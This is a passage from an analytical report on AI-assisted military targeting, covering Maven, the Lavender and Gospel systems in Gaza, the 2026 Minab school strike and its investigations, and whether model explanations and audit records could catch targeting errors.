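If the first report is right, the drafted justifications are the closest thing to an explanation that Maven's users are known to have received. But a legal justification argues for a strike and need not reflect how the software ranked the target. If a database wrongly listed a school as a barracks, a language model could still write a fluent justification for attacking the school.

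Officials say humans still approve every target, Newser notes, but how long they take is not public. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can work at once and prepare targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but gives no figure.

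### Systems reported in Gaza

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) reports that Israel prepares lists of targets before a conflict and uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. The most detailed allegations, about a system called Lavender, come from a 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

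The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Reviewers didn't have to examine why the software had flagged someone or look at the raw intelligence. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It has spoken more openly about another system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, with an analyst making a separate identification. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Lavender without seeing its outputs and the reviewers' records.

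A faithful explanation might have helped reviewers catch some of the alleged errors. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If an explanation showed that a score depended on one phone, a reviewer could check who carried it now. But nobody can do that in 20 seconds, so the explanation would help only if the reviewer also had time to investigate.

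Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses an invented case to illustrate how software can display the reasons for a score without anyone checking them. An analyst sees a man's risk score of seven out of ten, along with the social media posts, contacts and locations behind it. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence of what any military does.

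### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Munitions experts identified the remains of a Tomahawk missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and that an investigation was nearly finished. The investigator had already submitted a report in April, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. Most of what is known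 about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Their accounts largely agree about the data. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. By 2016 it had its own walls, but the American target database still listed it as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool not connected to the database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

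Intelligence officers are supposed to verify older targets against newer images or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. CNN's sources alleged that senior commanders bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence for "expediency". These warnings were built into the software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

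AI's role in the strike is disputed. Officials confirm that the campaign used AI, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role in this strike. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. Later that month, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people for the error.

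In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Its sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this doesn't settle whether Maven recommended the target.

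The two views are less opposed than they seem, because software can pass on a wrong entry that people failed to correct, and people can then approve the result without checking it.

The Pentagon has not released any record of why Maven recommended the site, if it did. Cohen describes interviews with the service members involved, and The Decoder describes faults in databases, but neither mentions investigators using a log of the software's output. The investigators may have had one, since most of the inquiry is secret.

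### Whether an explanation would have exposed the error

The answer depends on what Maven did and which information it had:

| What may have happened | What a faithful explanation would show | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven had only the old database entry | The recommendation depends on an entry that lists a military site | Not by itself, because the entry looks valid |
| Maven also had newer images but gave them little weight | The old entry outweighed signs of a school | Yes, if somebody read it |
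| People chose the site and Maven only ranked it | Why the site ranked above or below others | Probably not |

The public accounts fit the first row best, though they don't rule out the others. An explanation of a model can include only information that reached the model. If the 2019 note never left the analyst's tool, no explanation of Maven's output could have included it.

A counterfactual re-run would have the same limitation. Suppose an investigator changes the entry from "military site" to "school" and the recommendation disappears. This shows that the recommendation depended on the entry, but it doesn't show which version is true. The investigator needs evidence about the site itself to determine that. Satellite images showed playground markings, and Reuters found the school's website and its listing in a local business directory, according to Airwars.

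The explanation could still help by pointing to the entry and giving its age. But if CNN's sources are right, the software already warned that the intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead anyway. An investigator could find that failure in a record of which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and when, but not in a map of the model's attention.

A check against independent data would address the error more directly. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for human review. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

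Such checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have a badly outdated entry, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the other 990. Reviewers would get about 59 warnings, of which only 9 would be real. Commanders in a hurry might dismiss the warnings, so somebody has to be responsible for resolving each one before a strike.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm. That is informed opinion, but the programme was meant to prevent the kind of error that apparently led to the civilian harm in Minab.

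Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military normally reviews a notable strike in three stages, the last of which draws on all the available intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered the last stage for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

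The same kind of review could help test predictions like Meng's model's. According to Cohen, a third-stage review of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. The head of the agency that conducted the review later lost his job. If analysts expect to be punished for an unwelcome result, developers may never get reliable outcome data to compare with their models' predictions.

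### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony that a person can be formally responsible for a strike without having real control over it.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". An approval log would show that someone pressed the button, but not whether they had considered the evidence. People may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. In Ukraine, AI has cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that this speed can make it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised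 real judgement.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that small changes to a statistical system's input can change its output substantially, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

Investigators can still re-run a case without understanding how the network works, but only if the military has saved the model, its settings and its inputs. Otherwise, a later explanation may describe a different version of the model or a database since corrected. In the Minab case, correcting the school's entry without keeping the old one would destroy the most important evidence.

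The testimony helps identify what can go wrong, but Oliverio's account of it contains no measurements of how often reviewers catch errors and no example of an explanation from a deployed system.

### How European forces organise targeting

In a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Tollast and colleagues say that public attention has focused on technology and neglected organisation and procedure. The study concentrates on Britain, which is developing a "Digital Targeting Web" to link its sensors, decision-makers and weapons. They say such seamless links are more a vision than a reality, despite progress in Ukraine and the Iran war.

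They recommend delegating more decisions, training commanders for fast digital operations and setting clear rules for human control. They also want allies to align their procedures and systems, partly so that two forces do not strike the same target. If one country's sensor feeds another country's software and a third country's officer approves the strike, investigators will also need compatible records from all three.

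Tollast and colleagues cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take just under 17 hours, which three people could cover in a working day. At ten minutes each, it would take 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A force that buys the software without providing enough reviewers for the longer review has in effect chosen the shorter one, however good the explanations are.

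Reviewers must answer some questions that are not about the model. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) notes that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still turn an ally or a local community against the force that carried it out. Summers argues that existing oversight can't keep up with machine speed, and that governments should agree now on which judgements to leave to people.

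### What outsiders cannot compare

Nobody outside the US military can calculate whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate, because the number of strikes it assisted is classified. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But other things may have changed at the same time, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

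Even a full list of assisted and unassisted strikes might mislead. If forces used Maven mostly for urgent strikes in crowded places, those strikes could kill more civilians even if the software helped. In the same way, repair crews seemed to cause long outages because dispatchers sent them to the worst damage. A fair comparison would need similar cases with and without the software, and the same effort to count casualties in both.

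The available evidence is also selective. Minab became a well-documented case because many children died, journalists found images and families, and officials leaked parts of the inquiry. There might be no public record of a wrong strike on an isolated house, or of an attack that a reviewer cancelled because of an explanation. Sources also have reasons to emphasise different causes, since blaming the software can protect commanders and blaming human error can protect the software's developers and the officials who promoted it.

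No military has published a test of the explanations its targeting software gives. An experiment like the one suggested for Meng's explanations would work here. Analysts could review old cases, including some with errors that investigators had already confirmed, so the test need not reveal current targets. The military could then publish how many errors the analysts caught with and without explanations, how many valid targets they rejected and how long the reviews took.
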